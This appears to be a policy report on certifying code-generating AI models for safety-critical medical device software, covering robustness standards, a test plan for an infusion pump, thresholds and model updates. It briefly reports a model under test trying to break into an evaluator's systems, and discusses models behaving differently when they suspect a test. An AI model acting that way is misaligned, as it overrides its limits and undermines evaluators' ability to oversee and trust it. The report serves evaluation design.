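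When rules call for reviewing one product at a time, regulators can also miss a fault that one model has introduced into many manufacturers' products. Each regulatory file would describe a single faulty pump, and someone would have to compare the files to find the common cause. Requiring reports of faults traced to a code-generating model would address this more directly than a robustness certificate.

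Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely. The FAA similarly applies existing duties to work done with AI. This approach has a practical advantage, because a drug pump's manufacturer knows what a double dose would do, whereas the provider of a general-purpose model can't know whether a function will end up in a pump or a canteen menu. The manufacturer can also add a mechanical flow limiter, test the finished device and recall it.

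Responsibility for the product also gives the manufacturer a reason to choose a better model where that matters. If it had to use a certified model, it might check the code less carefully, and patients could be worse off. Current medical and aviation rules therefore seem right to hold the manufacturer mainly responsible for the code itself. This depends on manufacturers actually verifying the code, which becomes harder as models produce more of it.

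It is less convincing for US banks, because the transfer-limit program falls outside the model-risk guidance and the OCC's framework is not binding. Banks still have general duties to operate safely, but these are less specific than DORA's requirements to review source code and separate approval from implementation. Similar requirements would probably do more to catch the midnight fault than a robustness score for the coding assistant would.

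The clearest gap concerns models that do part of the checking. Aviation's approach to tool qualification covers such models. IEC 62304 requires the pump's manufacturer to verify its requirements, but it has no graded scheme for deciding how much to trust a model that writes or reviews those requirements. Even a company that accepts the duty to qualify such a model has no agreed robustness test to run.

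## What an evaluation standard would need to specify

Standards bodies have published or drafted several documents on testing AI systems for robustness, and a certifier could borrow much of its procedure from them. But the committees mostly had classifiers and similar models in mind, so these documents don't define what counts as a correct program.

### What existing standards supply

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021) gives background on existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its main examples of performance measures are for classification and for interpolation, where a model estimates a number. An evaluator scoring programs needs a different measure, such as pass@k.

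ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on mathematical proofs of robustness, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change (ISO, 2023). This definition suits a model that labels photographs, but a code-generating model can correctly answer two wordings of the dose-cap request with two different programs, which would count as instability. ISO also calls self-attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, the hardest part of such a network to verify.

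The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical testing, comes closest to what a certifier needs. ISO (2025) would require evaluators to list the input changes they expect, set a threshold before the test and justify it. They would test the changes separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. The draft contains no numerical thresholds. It refers evaluators to other documents for performance measures on classification, regression, clustering, recommendation and language tasks, but to none for generated code. The British version, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), went out for comment in February 2026.

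ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which ISO (2025) treats as complements to testing. It prescribes no single approach for all AI systems. It seems to be unfinished. The final draft went back to the committee in October 2025 after a vote, and ISO (2026) registered a second draft for formal approval in February 2026. ANSI, the US standards body, lists it as a draft in its web store. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a finished part of the same series, applies general software-testing standards to AI. It lists related parts on red teaming and generative prompts, which may eventually be more useful for code generators.

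The most practical guide for testers is *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (TR 103 910, 2025), published by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. It describes eleven test methods, but its measures of correctness are for classification, regression, clustering and reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to programs either. ETSI also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to show that tests of a machine-learning system are complete.

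### Scope, tasks and input changes

A certificate needs to specify a permitted use, such as "C functions of up to 100 lines that calculate or limit doses". Otherwise, a manufacturer could take a model that did well on short Python puzzles and have it write an alarm system in C. The 24029-3 draft gives the example of a speech recognition system built for the German spoken in Germany. Testers may also try it on Austrian German, which gives users helpful information but does not make the system suitable for Austria. Similarly, a test report could include scores for Ada while the certificate covers only C. The permitted use must also specify whether the model may write requirements or tests, because mistakes in those weaken the checks on everything else.

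The tasks should come from real requirements within that scope, and the evaluator should keep them secret, because a model may have seen the answers to published tasks in training. Sending a task to a hosted model also reveals it to the provider. To prevent this, the evaluator could run the test on isolated machines or make the provider promise not to keep the requests. The safest option is to use each task only once, but then every test needs a new set.

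The result can also depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose 270 of 300 tasks involve simple arithmetic and 30 involve timing. A model that solves 268 of the arithmetic tasks and 24 of the timing tasks scores 97% overall, but it fails a fifth of the timing tasks, which include the dose cap. Paul and colleagues distinguish macro robustness, which is consistent performance across different situations, from micro robustness, which is resistance to small changes in a single request. A certificate for critical software should require both. The 24029-3 draft would help because it requires evaluators to compare the results for each part of the domain with a separate threshold.

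The standard would also need to specify which input changes to test. Paul and colleagues require that the changed requests represent real use (validity) and cover all variations up to some distance from the original (completeness). Completeness is realistic only for narrow changes, such as giving one variable a name from a fixed list. For rewordings, the standard would have to specify how many of each kind to include. Otherwise a provider could fill the test with typos, which current models probably handle well.

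Someone must also confirm that each rewording preserves the meaning. A provider has an interest in rejecting the rewordings on which its model failed, so this check should happen before anyone runs the model. Two engineers who know the product could judge each rewording independently and discard it if they disagree.

### The attacker and the oracle

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) groups attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. It also gives criteria for sufficient testing, including the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. A pump manufacturer can't measure that on a hosted model, and a high share would not show that the generated code is safe.

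The standard should set the number of attempts an attacker may make, because a fixed number makes results easier to check and compare. Liu and colleagues assume only that an attacker cannot make "a vast number of queries", which would let one laboratory stop after 100 attempts and another continue to 100,000. The standard should also list the inputs that the attacker may change and define a successful attack.

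The oracle is probably the hardest item to specify. ISO (2020) calls the difficulty of determining expected results the main challenge in testing AI systems. Programs have an advantage over most AI outputs because testers can run them, but someone still has to know what the programs should do.

Metamorphic testing, one of ETSI's eleven methods, can expose some faults without anyone having to work out the correct outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, moving every dose in a pump's history 15 minutes later should not change which doses the pump allows. The clock-hour program fails this test because it allows 10 mg doses at 13:55 and 14:05 but refuses the second when they move to 14:10 and 14:20. ETSI warns that a system can pass such tests and still be wrong; for example, a program with a limit of 100 mg instead of 10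 mg would pass this one.

The standard would need to specify the oracle, which is the check that decides whether generated code is correct. Otherwise, a model can score higher just because its tests are weaker. Evaluators can test the oracle before using it by planting faulty programs among correct ones. If it catches all of 60 planted faults, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. The planted faults need to resemble the mistakes that models make, including misread requirements.

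The model must also be unable to reach the oracle. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and triggered a security alert. An evaluator should therefore cut off network access and confirm in advance that a correct program can pass each task.

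### Samples and thresholds

The standard has to fix the number of unrelated tasks, the number of wordings per task and the number of runs per wording. The number of wordings can determine whether a model passes. If a model has an independent 98% chance of success on each wording, it will solve 94% of tasks under every wording when each task has three, but only 82% when each has ten. With a 90% threshold, it would pass only the three-wording test.

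A certifier can derive the threshold from the share of faulty functions tolerated in the product after checking. In the next table, the manufacturer's checks are assumed to miss 1 in 20 faulty functions. The tolerated shares are illustrative, and a regulator would have to justify the real ones.

| Medical software class | Faulty functions tolerated after checking | Average pass rate the model needs | Tasks solved under all five rewordings, if failures are independent |
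|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 1 in 200 | 90% | 59% |
| B | About 1 in 400 | 95% | 77% |
| C | About 1 in 2,000 | 99% | 95% |

The thresholds depend heavily on the manufacturer's checks. If the manufacturer used a prover that missed only 1 in 10,000 faulty functions, a model that was right one time in five would still meet the Class C limit. A single pass mark for all models would be needlessly strict for manufacturers with good checks and too lenient for those with poor ones. A certificate could avoid this by stating the weakest checks a manufacturer may use with the model.

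### Configuration, tester and report

The certificate should identify the exact configuration tested, or a provider could submit a full-precision model and then sell a compressed one under the same name. Under the 24029-3 draft, evaluators should check whether a change in numerical precision or serving software takes a network outside its thresholds. The rules for retesting after other changes need to be just as explicit.

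Testers also need to be independent of the provider, which might otherwise try many configurations and submit only the best result. Liu and colleagues made many comparisons among related models without correcting for multiple comparisons, because they considered these repeated tests of one hypothesis. This may be acceptable in exploratory research, but a certifier should register every attempt in advance and count it.

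The report should give the number of failures for each kind of task and change, and describe the harm that each faulty program could cause. Calling a model "96% robust" would hide whether the other 4% of programs show a wrong icon or double a dose. If the evaluator uses each task only once, it can publish the tasks with the results so others can check its judgments.

### A test plan for the pump

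The following plan tests whether one code generator configuration may be used to write an infusion pump's dose-control functions, including the dose cap. Engineers would still verify every function. The numbers are a starting point for discussion.

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Use and language | C functions of up to 100 lines that calculate, limit or record doses, each based on 1 approved requirement. The model may not write requirements or tests. |
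| Tasks | 300 unpublished requirements from past pump projects: 100 on dose arithmetic, 100 on timing (including the dose cap), and 100 on alarms and buttons. The laboratory uses each task once. |
| Input changes | 5 meaning-preserving changes per task: 3 rephrasings by engineers, 1 version with typos, and 1 with renamed variables in the existing code. Another edit changes the required program. Before the test, 2 pump engineers check all 6. |
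| Attacker | Sees only the model's output, and can rename variables and edit comments in existing code. Makes 1,000 attempts on each of 30 tasks. |
| Oracle | A reference program and 10,000 input sequences per task, including boundary cases. It must first catch 60 of 60 planted faults. A clarifying question counts as a failure, because 2 engineers have confirmed that the request is clear. |
| Samples | 5 runs of each original request and 1 run of each edited request. This gives 11 programs per task, or 3,300 in all. |
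| Thresholds (Class C) | At least 1,485 of the 1,500 meaning-preserving versions correct. At least 292 of 300 tasks correct under all 5 versions, with at least 95 in each group of 100. At least 297 of 300 correct programs after edits that change the requirement. No attack that gets an overdose past the manufacturer's checks. |
| Configuration | 1 fixed set of weights, instructions, tools and serving software, at temperature 0, on the manufacturer's own machines. The laboratory records a checksum for every file. |
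| Tester | A laboratory that has done no other work for the provider or manufacturer for 3 years. It registers 1 attempt in advance and charges the same fee whatever the result. |
| Report | All counts, tasks and faulty programs, within 30 days. The result covers only this configuration. |

Much of the cost would be human work. Each of the two engineers would have to judge 1,800 edited requests, which would take 150 hours at five minutes per request. Formal specifications would make a stronger oracle than tests. But writing 300 of them would take 600 person-weeks, assuming two person-weeks each, about what the Scania modules took. A consortium of pump manufacturers might be able to pay for that, but a small manufacturer could not.

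### How two choices reverse the verdict

Suppose the model solves all five meaning-preserving versions of 288 of the 300 tasks and meets every other threshold. On 7 of the remaining tasks, it writes at least one faulty program. On the other 5, it asks a clarifying question about one version and writes correct programs for the other four.

Under the plan, the model fails because it needs to pass 292 tasks, the number required for 95% confidence that its true pass rate is above 95%. Another evaluator might require only an observed score of 95%, which is 285 tasks. A third might keep the stricter rule but ignore the clarifying questions, because a question can't cause an overdose.

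| | Questions count as failures (288 tasks solved) | Questions do not count as failures (293 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score must reach 95% (285 tasks) | Pass | Pass |
| 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95% (292 tasks) | Fail | Pass |

Changing either choice reverses the verdict, even though the model and its programs stay the same. The stricter rule would wrongly reject a model with a true rate of 96% about 85% of the time, while the more lenient rule would wrongly accept a model with a true rate of 94% more than a quarter of the time. For Class C software, wrongly accepting a model is worse than wrongly rejecting one, which favours the stricter rule. It is less clear how to treat questions, and a separate limit on needless questions might work better than either option in the table. Most importantly, the laboratory should make both choices before it sees the results.

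### Training to the test

Once a certificate has commercial value, developers will train their models to earn it. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kinds of edit, so some of the improvement they measured may come from the models' familiarity with those edits.

This kind of training can make a model more useful if the test contains the rewordings that engineers actually use. The danger is that the model learns only the particular tasks, or a narrow set of edits, and its score rises without any benefit to manufacturers.

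The 24029-3 draft recommends keeping the test data independent of the training data as far as is practical, but an evaluator can't confirm this if the provider keeps its training data secret. Writing new tasks after the provider has fixed the model's weights is more reliable. The laboratory could also leave one kind of edit out of the published catalogue. If a model scores 99% on the published kinds and 90% on the unpublished one, it has probably learned to handle the published kinds specifically. Each test reveals the unpublished kind, so the laboratory needs a new one every time.

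### Tasks that don't resemble the job

In benchmarks such as HumanEval, each task is to write one short, self-contained function. In a real pump's software, changing the dose cap may affect the dose log, the clock and the alarms, and an agent has to work out which files matter. Paul and colleagues found that models were less robust on more complex tasks, so a good score on short functions may overstate how well a model handles a large codebase.

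The plan deals with this by limiting the certificate to functions of up to 100 lines. That is honest, but it leaves out much of what manufacturers want agents to do. Testing an agent on whole projects would take far longer per task, so a laboratory might complete only 30 tasks. Even if the tasks were unrelated and the agent passed all of them, the laboratory could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%, at 95% confidence.

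Even scores on realistic tasks may not predict the faults that engineers later find in a model's code. Certifying a model for work across a whole codebase would be premature until someone has compared the two.

### Models that suspect a test

A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI systems tested before release are losing several of the properties that make them possible to monitor. That finding concerns the oversight of AI agents and doesn't show that a model writes more accurate code when it suspects a test.

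It is still worth checking whether a model recognises the test and takes more care than usual, which could happen if a laboratory's requests look different from everyday project work. The laboratory could randomly choose half the tasks to send openly and slip the other half into normal project work. With 300 tasks in each half, the comparison would very probably reveal a drop from 97% to 90%, but could easily miss one from 97% to 96%. If the scores clearly differ, the certificate should use the one from normal work.

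## Certifying a model that changes with each update

A laboratory tests one configuration of a code-generating model, on particular machines in a particular week. By the time the laboratory issues a certificate, the provider may have retrained the model, edited its instructions or moved it to different machines. The certificate is useful to a pump manufacturer only if it specifies which of these changes invalidate it.

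### What must stay fixed

Anything that can change the generated code belongs to the configuration.

| Part | A change that could alter the dose cap |
|---|---|
| Weights | After further training, the model starts to read "in an hour" as a clock hour |
| Instructions | A new line asks for shorter answers, and the model leaves out a check for negative doses |
| Sampling settings | The provider lowers the default reasoning effort, and the model no longer considers two doses on either side of an hour boundary |
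| Connected tools | An agent loses access to the compiler and returns code that it has never compiled |
| Retrieved documents | The agent reads a guide to an old version of the pump's clock library |
| Serving hardware and software | A new processor adds numbers in a different order, and a nearly tied token takes first place |

Changes to instructions and settings can make a code generator worse even when the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been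 idle for an hour, so the agent lost track of why it had made its edits. On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Each of the three changes reached different users at different times, so two engineers at the same firm could have had different configurations on the same day. None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' own programs call the model. A manufacturer that used the API and wrote its own instructions would have avoided all three.

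An agent's tools can affect its score more than its instructions do. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, reran public coding tests after cutting off the agents' internet access and hiding each project's history, where an agent might find the published fix. On one test, the score fell by less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. The computer that runs the agent's tools can also change the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore reports scores on this benchmark for each combination of model and agent software.

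Whether a generated program runs can depend on the documents retrieved for the model. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested models on several versions of a quantum programming toolkit. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, often wrote code that nearly worked but used outdated interfaces. Giving a model notes on the changes repaired many of these programs, though it worked much better for version 2.0 than for version 1.3.

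A provider can also degrade a hosted model by accident. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that served Claude in August and September 2025, while the models' names and weights stayed the same. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

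A certificate should limit the length of the conversation that precedes a request, even though that conversation is an input and not part of the configuration. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks each, in eight-turn conversations that kept adding requirements. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, later turns broke behaviour that had been correct earlier. A certificate based on single requests would provide little evidence about how a model handles an engineer's eighth request in one session.

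### Hard cases

| Case | Same configuration? |
|---|---|
| Same weights, new instructions | No |
| Same name, new weights | No |
| New name, but every file and setting is the same | Yes |
| A compressed copy | No |
| Same weights on new hardware | Not until someone shows that the outputs match |

A model's name can stay the same when the model changes, or change when the model doesn't, so the certificate should list file checksums, which change if anyone alters a file. A manufacturer can compute them for a model on its own machines, but for a hosted model it has to rely on what the provider reports.

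A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper machines. This changes the weights slightly, so some tokens with nearly equal probabilities will change rank. Even the rounding of intermediate sums can affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, run at temperature zero on a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 setups. The setups differed only in the type and number of processors and in how many requests the software handled together. The variation almost disappeared when the software used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. These figures don't carry over to code because they come from a mathematics contest, but they are a good reason to retest a compressed copy.

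A strict rule would void the certificate after any change, even a graphics driver update. An easy way to relax the rule for changes that are not meant to affect the outputs is to have the manufacturer run the same requests before and after the change, at temperature zero, and compare the programs character by character. Identical programs are equally correct, so this comparison requires no oracle. If the programs match for all of 3,000 unrelated requests, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the change alters fewer than about 1 program in 1,000. Engineers then have to judge only the programs that differ. The method won't work for new weights, which would probably alter the text of most programs, or for a hosted model whose output varies even without an update.

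### How GPT-4 fell from 52% to 10%

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known measurement of behaviour drift, a change over time in how a model responds to the same requests, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 50 easy LeetCode problems each and submitted the answers, unedited, to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June answers.

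The June version scored lower because it had started to put a line of formatting marks before and after its code, not because it had become worse at programming. The prompt asked for the code only, and the judge could not run a file that contained those marks. When the researchers removed them, the judge accepted 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers. That is a rise from 26 to 35 correct programs out of 50, and some of the rise could be chance.

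| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answers as given | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, answers as given | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

The researchers' measure, "directly executable", combines whether the program is correct with whether the answer contains anything besides the program. A manufacturer whose software copied answers straight into a project would have seen the project break in June, and would have noticed at once because nothing compiled. An engineer who copied the code by hand would have been slightly better off. The configuration therefore includes the few lines of software that strip formatting from an answer, and the certifier should report formatting failures separately from faulty programs. Otherwise a harmless layout change could void a certificate, or better formatting could mask a real fall in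 correctness.

### Programs that a better model gets wrong

A new version can have a higher average score and still fail tasks that the old one solved. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Cursor's tests changed the tools around one model, whereas *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of successive open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every update raised the average score on both Python benchmarks, but the new versions failed between 10% and 25% of the tasks that the old ones had solved.

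The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised the score on HumanEval by 1.2 percentage points, or about two tasks out of 164. The new version failed 15 tasks that the old one had solved, and solved about 17 that the old one had failed. In one of the newly failed tasks, n cars drive towards n other cars, and the program must count the collisions. The old version correctly returned n × n, but the new version returned n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs within a single group of n cars.

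The flip rates would have to be lower for stronger models. If two versions each solve 95% of tasks, the new one fails 5%, so at most 5% of all tasks can go from solved to failed. A manufacturer should still check which tasks those are, because an update that fixes one display function and breaks the dose cap leaves the average unchanged.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs of a flip, such as the model's confidence or a large difference between the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same program. No single sign worked best in every case. In two coding trials, they sent the 10% or so of requests with the strongest warning signs back to the old version, which repaired about 30% of the flips. That is better than choosing requests at random but far too weak to protect a pump. The method also requires running both versions side by side and having access to their internal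 probabilities.

Updates can also cause regressions that a pass rate would not show. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on correctness, code quality and speed, using Python tasks. Moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o made the handling of missing imports up to 50% worse. Code from GPT-4o-mini was up to 80% worse in execution time than code from GPT-4o, though the smaller, cheaper model should not be expected to match GPT-4o. Further training on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%. Syntax errors and missing imports are easy to catch. Slower code is more worrying for a pump, which has to raise an alarm within a fixed time, and ordinary tests of a function's output would not reveal it.

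### Five ways to handle an update

| Remedy | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze one version | Stops changes to the model | Keeps the old version's faults |
| Retest in full | Detects any fall that is large enough for the sample | Needs many new tasks for every update |
| Retest only what changed | Saves work when a change has a known, limited effect | Nobody knows which behaviour new weights affect |
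| Approve a range of changes in advance | Makes routine changes quick | Cannot cover a new model that nobody foresaw |
| Monitor in use | Can detect changes that nobody announced | Engineers may have used faulty code before the alarm |

### The cost of a full retest

Suppose the certified version solves 95% of tasks, and the certifier wants to know whether an update has cut this to 93%. The certifier accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real fall of this size. If each version gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per version is

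n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 1,740

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two scores, and 0.02 is the fall to be detected. Detecting a fall half that size would require roughly four times as many tasks.

If writing and checking one task takes an engineer half a day, 1,740 tasks take 870 working days, or about two months for twenty engineers. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in mid-April, so the next version could be out by the time the engineers finished.

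Giving both versions the same tasks is cheaper, because only the tasks on which they disagree help to separate them. If D is the share of tasks that exactly one version solves, then

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / 0.02²

If 3% of tasks change from pass to fail in the new version and 1% change from fail to pass, D, the share of tasks whose result changes, is 4%, and the certifier needs about 620 tasks. If the shares are 6% and 4%, D is 10% and the certifier needs about 1,550, so pairing saves few tasks. In Sheng and Lu's comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on HumanEval, D was about 20%. Pairing would have cut the number of tasks needed to detect a given change by roughly 45%.

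To pair results, a laboratory that uses each task only once must run both versions on new tasks, which it can't do if the provider has withdrawn the old version. It could instead reuse the old tasks and the old version's results, but the new version may have been trained on those tasks.

Both versions also need several test runs. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise, and the same applies to a 2-point drop.

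A comparison may detect no fall because it used too few tasks. With 300 tasks per version, the number in the test plan for the pump, a certifier would detect a fall from 95% to 93% of tasks solved only about 27% of the time. If detecting no fall were enough to pass, a provider that wanted to pass would test as little as possible. It is better to make the provider show that any fall is smaller than 2 percentage points. If both versions really solve 95% of tasks, the provider needs about 1,470 separate tasks per version for an 80% chance of passing, and a provider that runs too few will usually fail.

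The certifier should also keep the original pass mark. If it compared each version only with the one before, a model could lose a percentage point with every update, and a test with 1,740 tasks per version would miss each such loss about 64% of the time.

### Retesting only what changed

Engineers who change ordinary software can often trace which functions the change affects and test only those. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was published with a similar rule for updates to the benchmark. After a change to the tasks or the agent's environment, everyone must run the models again. After a change to the checker, they need only regrade the stored answers. After a change to the documentation, the old results still stand.

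A certifier could adopt this rule for changes to its own test. If it found that its oracle accepted the clock-hour program, it could correct the oracle and regrade every stored program in an afternoon. The rule is much harder to justify for changes to the model. Training can adjust billions of weights at once, and no one can trace which of them the dose cap depends on. Instructions are short enough to read, but a sentence about answer length does not look like a threat to coding quality, and Anthropic's first round of tests failed to catch one that was. New weights and new instructions therefore need a full retest.

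Test tasks also become less useful over time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 corrected 19 tasks and removed eight others, two because the latest models always solved them and two because their solutions had become public. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, no longer gave meaningful results because it had design faults and models had probably seen answers during training. A model that scores higher on the same tasks a year later may only be more familiar with them.

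### Freezing a version

A manufacturer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can keep the same version for years. If it uses a hosted model, it can request a dated version, but the provider still controls the hardware and can withdraw that version, making its certificate useless.

Freezing a model version preserves its certificate but leaves its weaknesses unfixed. GPT-4's June 2023 update, which broke the format of its code, also improved its defences against jailbreaks. In tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, a popular jailbreak got direct answers to 78% of sensitive questions from the March version and 31% from the June version. A firm that stayed with the March version to keep its software working would also have kept the weaker defences. Attackers also have more time to study a model that never changes, and an attack that works on it once will probably keep working.

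A frozen model also keeps using interfaces that libraries have since dropped, a problem the quantum computing study found even in recent models. This matters less for a pump, whose compiler and libraries may stay the same for years. Missing out on better models may be a bigger problem, because a newer model can find bugs that a frozen reviewer misses. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the code change that had made Claude Code forgetful, along with enough of the surrounding code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

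Freezing a model for the length of one project is a sensible compromise when engineers fully verify the code it writes. The engineers get consistent results, and their verification protects patients from the old version's faults. Freezing is riskier when the model helps check the code, because a fault it misses may reach a patient. In either case, the manufacturer should keep a list of the version's known weaknesses and decide in advance what kind of discovery would lead it to stop using that version. A contract could require the provider to give a year's notice before withdrawing the version, which would leave time to certify a successor.

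### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators already have a scheme for AI that changes after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance, from August 2025. An earlier final version, from December 2024, is the subject of a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). A plan of this kind has three parts:

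1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The method by which it will develop, test and introduce them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each. For a pump with a neural network that sets the dose from a patient's vital signs, the plan might allow retraining on data from more hospitals, specify the test that each retrained network must pass, and describe what could go wrong for patients unlike those in the new data. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

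The guidance covers AI inside devices, so it doesn't apply to a model that wrote the pump's code but isn't part of the pump. Such a plan would also save the manufacturer few applications. Updating the coding tool doesn't change the pump, so the update itself doesn't require a new application.

The three-part structure would still work well in a certificate for a coding tool or a tool-qualification agreement with a regulator. A manufacturer that runs its own model could list security patches to the serving software and additions to the library of reference documents as permitted changes. The method could be the character-by-character comparison, with two engineers judging every program that differs. The assessment would cover what happens if a patch alters a timing function, and how quickly the manufacturer could restore the old software.

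This structure doesn't work well for new weights from an outside AI company. A manufacturer that retrains its own small network knows roughly what will change, but a pump manufacturer can't describe an AI company's next flagship model in advance and has no say in its training. In its plan, the pump manufacturer could only promise to retest the new model in full, which it would have to do anyway.

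### When somebody else updates the model

The FDA took up this problem in August 2026, again for AI inside devices, in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper asks for comments and sets no policy. It acknowledges that a device can change because the underlying model's developer updates the model. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. The controls it is considering include change control plans and range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

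Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. The proposed tests would include rephrased inputs and repeated runs, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Some researchers want similar robustness testing for code generators, but the FDA would apply its tests to a complete product with a stated use.

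The paper also suggests voluntary master files. A model's developer would send the FDA confidential information about the model, and a device manufacturer could, with permission, refer to it in its own application. Morrison Foerster compares this to a gel capsule maker that shows its recipe to the regulator but not to the drug companies that buy the capsules. Innolitics says a file could include the sources of the training data, known failures, and commitments to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not mean the model was approved for any use, and that the device manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

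Master files would suit coding tools better than change control plans do, because the pump manufacturer lacks the same information whether the model runs inside the pump or writes its code. The most useful item would be notice of updates, since a manufacturer that knew of a change on the day it happened could stop using the model until it had run its tests. Secret training data matters less to a manufacturer that verifies every program. However, the files are voluntary, and according to the discussion paper, developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A group of manufacturers, or a regulator that made notice of updates a condition of accepting evidence about a model, would have more influence over developers than a single pump manufacturer.

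None of this is likely to become a rule soon. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington notes that the FDA's main guidance on AI in devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019.

### Monitoring in use

Retesting after each announced update will miss unannounced changes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a released product's design changes, whereas generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, has proposed since 2024 that manufacturers rerun a test every night to detect unexpected changes to a cloud provider's model.

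A nightly test detects large changes quickly. Fifty tasks would have exposed GPT-4's fall from 52% to 10% on the first night. Small changes take longer to detect. At 100 new tasks a night, a manufacturer would need more than 17 nights to reach 1,740 tasks. Anthropic's harmful instruction was live for only four days, and its deletion bug for about two weeks. Frequent tests also cause false alarms. With a 5% risk each night, a manufacturer has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 nights. It therefore needs a stricter nightly threshold, which makes small falls take even longer to detect.

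If the manufacturer's engineers record how many generated programs fail routine review and testing each week, a sudden rise will point to a change in the model without any extra testing. This count won't reveal an increase in faults that the routine checks miss, but occasional close inspection of accepted programs would help to find those.

### Code that engineers have already verified

Updating the model does not change programs it has already written. Once engineers have verified and stored the dose-cap function, it stays the same even if the provider retrains the model, withdraws it or goes out of business. The evidence from the function's tests and proofs also stays valid as long as the compiler, hardware and requirements do not change.

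This holds only if the manufacturer keeps the code. Some teams may prefer to store the request and regenerate the program for each release. They would get a new program every time, perhaps the clock-hour one, and have to verify it from the start. Using a new version of the model to change one line of an old function is safer, but an agent may rewrite more than the engineer asked for. Engineers can compare the old and new files to see what it changed, then repeat the checks that those changes affect.

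If a certificate lapses because the provider updated the model, the programs that the certified version wrote are no worse than before. But if the laboratory withdraws the certificate because its tests had missed a common fault, engineers need to review again every program they accepted partly because of it. The manufacturer can find those programs only if it recorded which configuration wrote each function and which checks engineers skipped or reduced because of the certificate.
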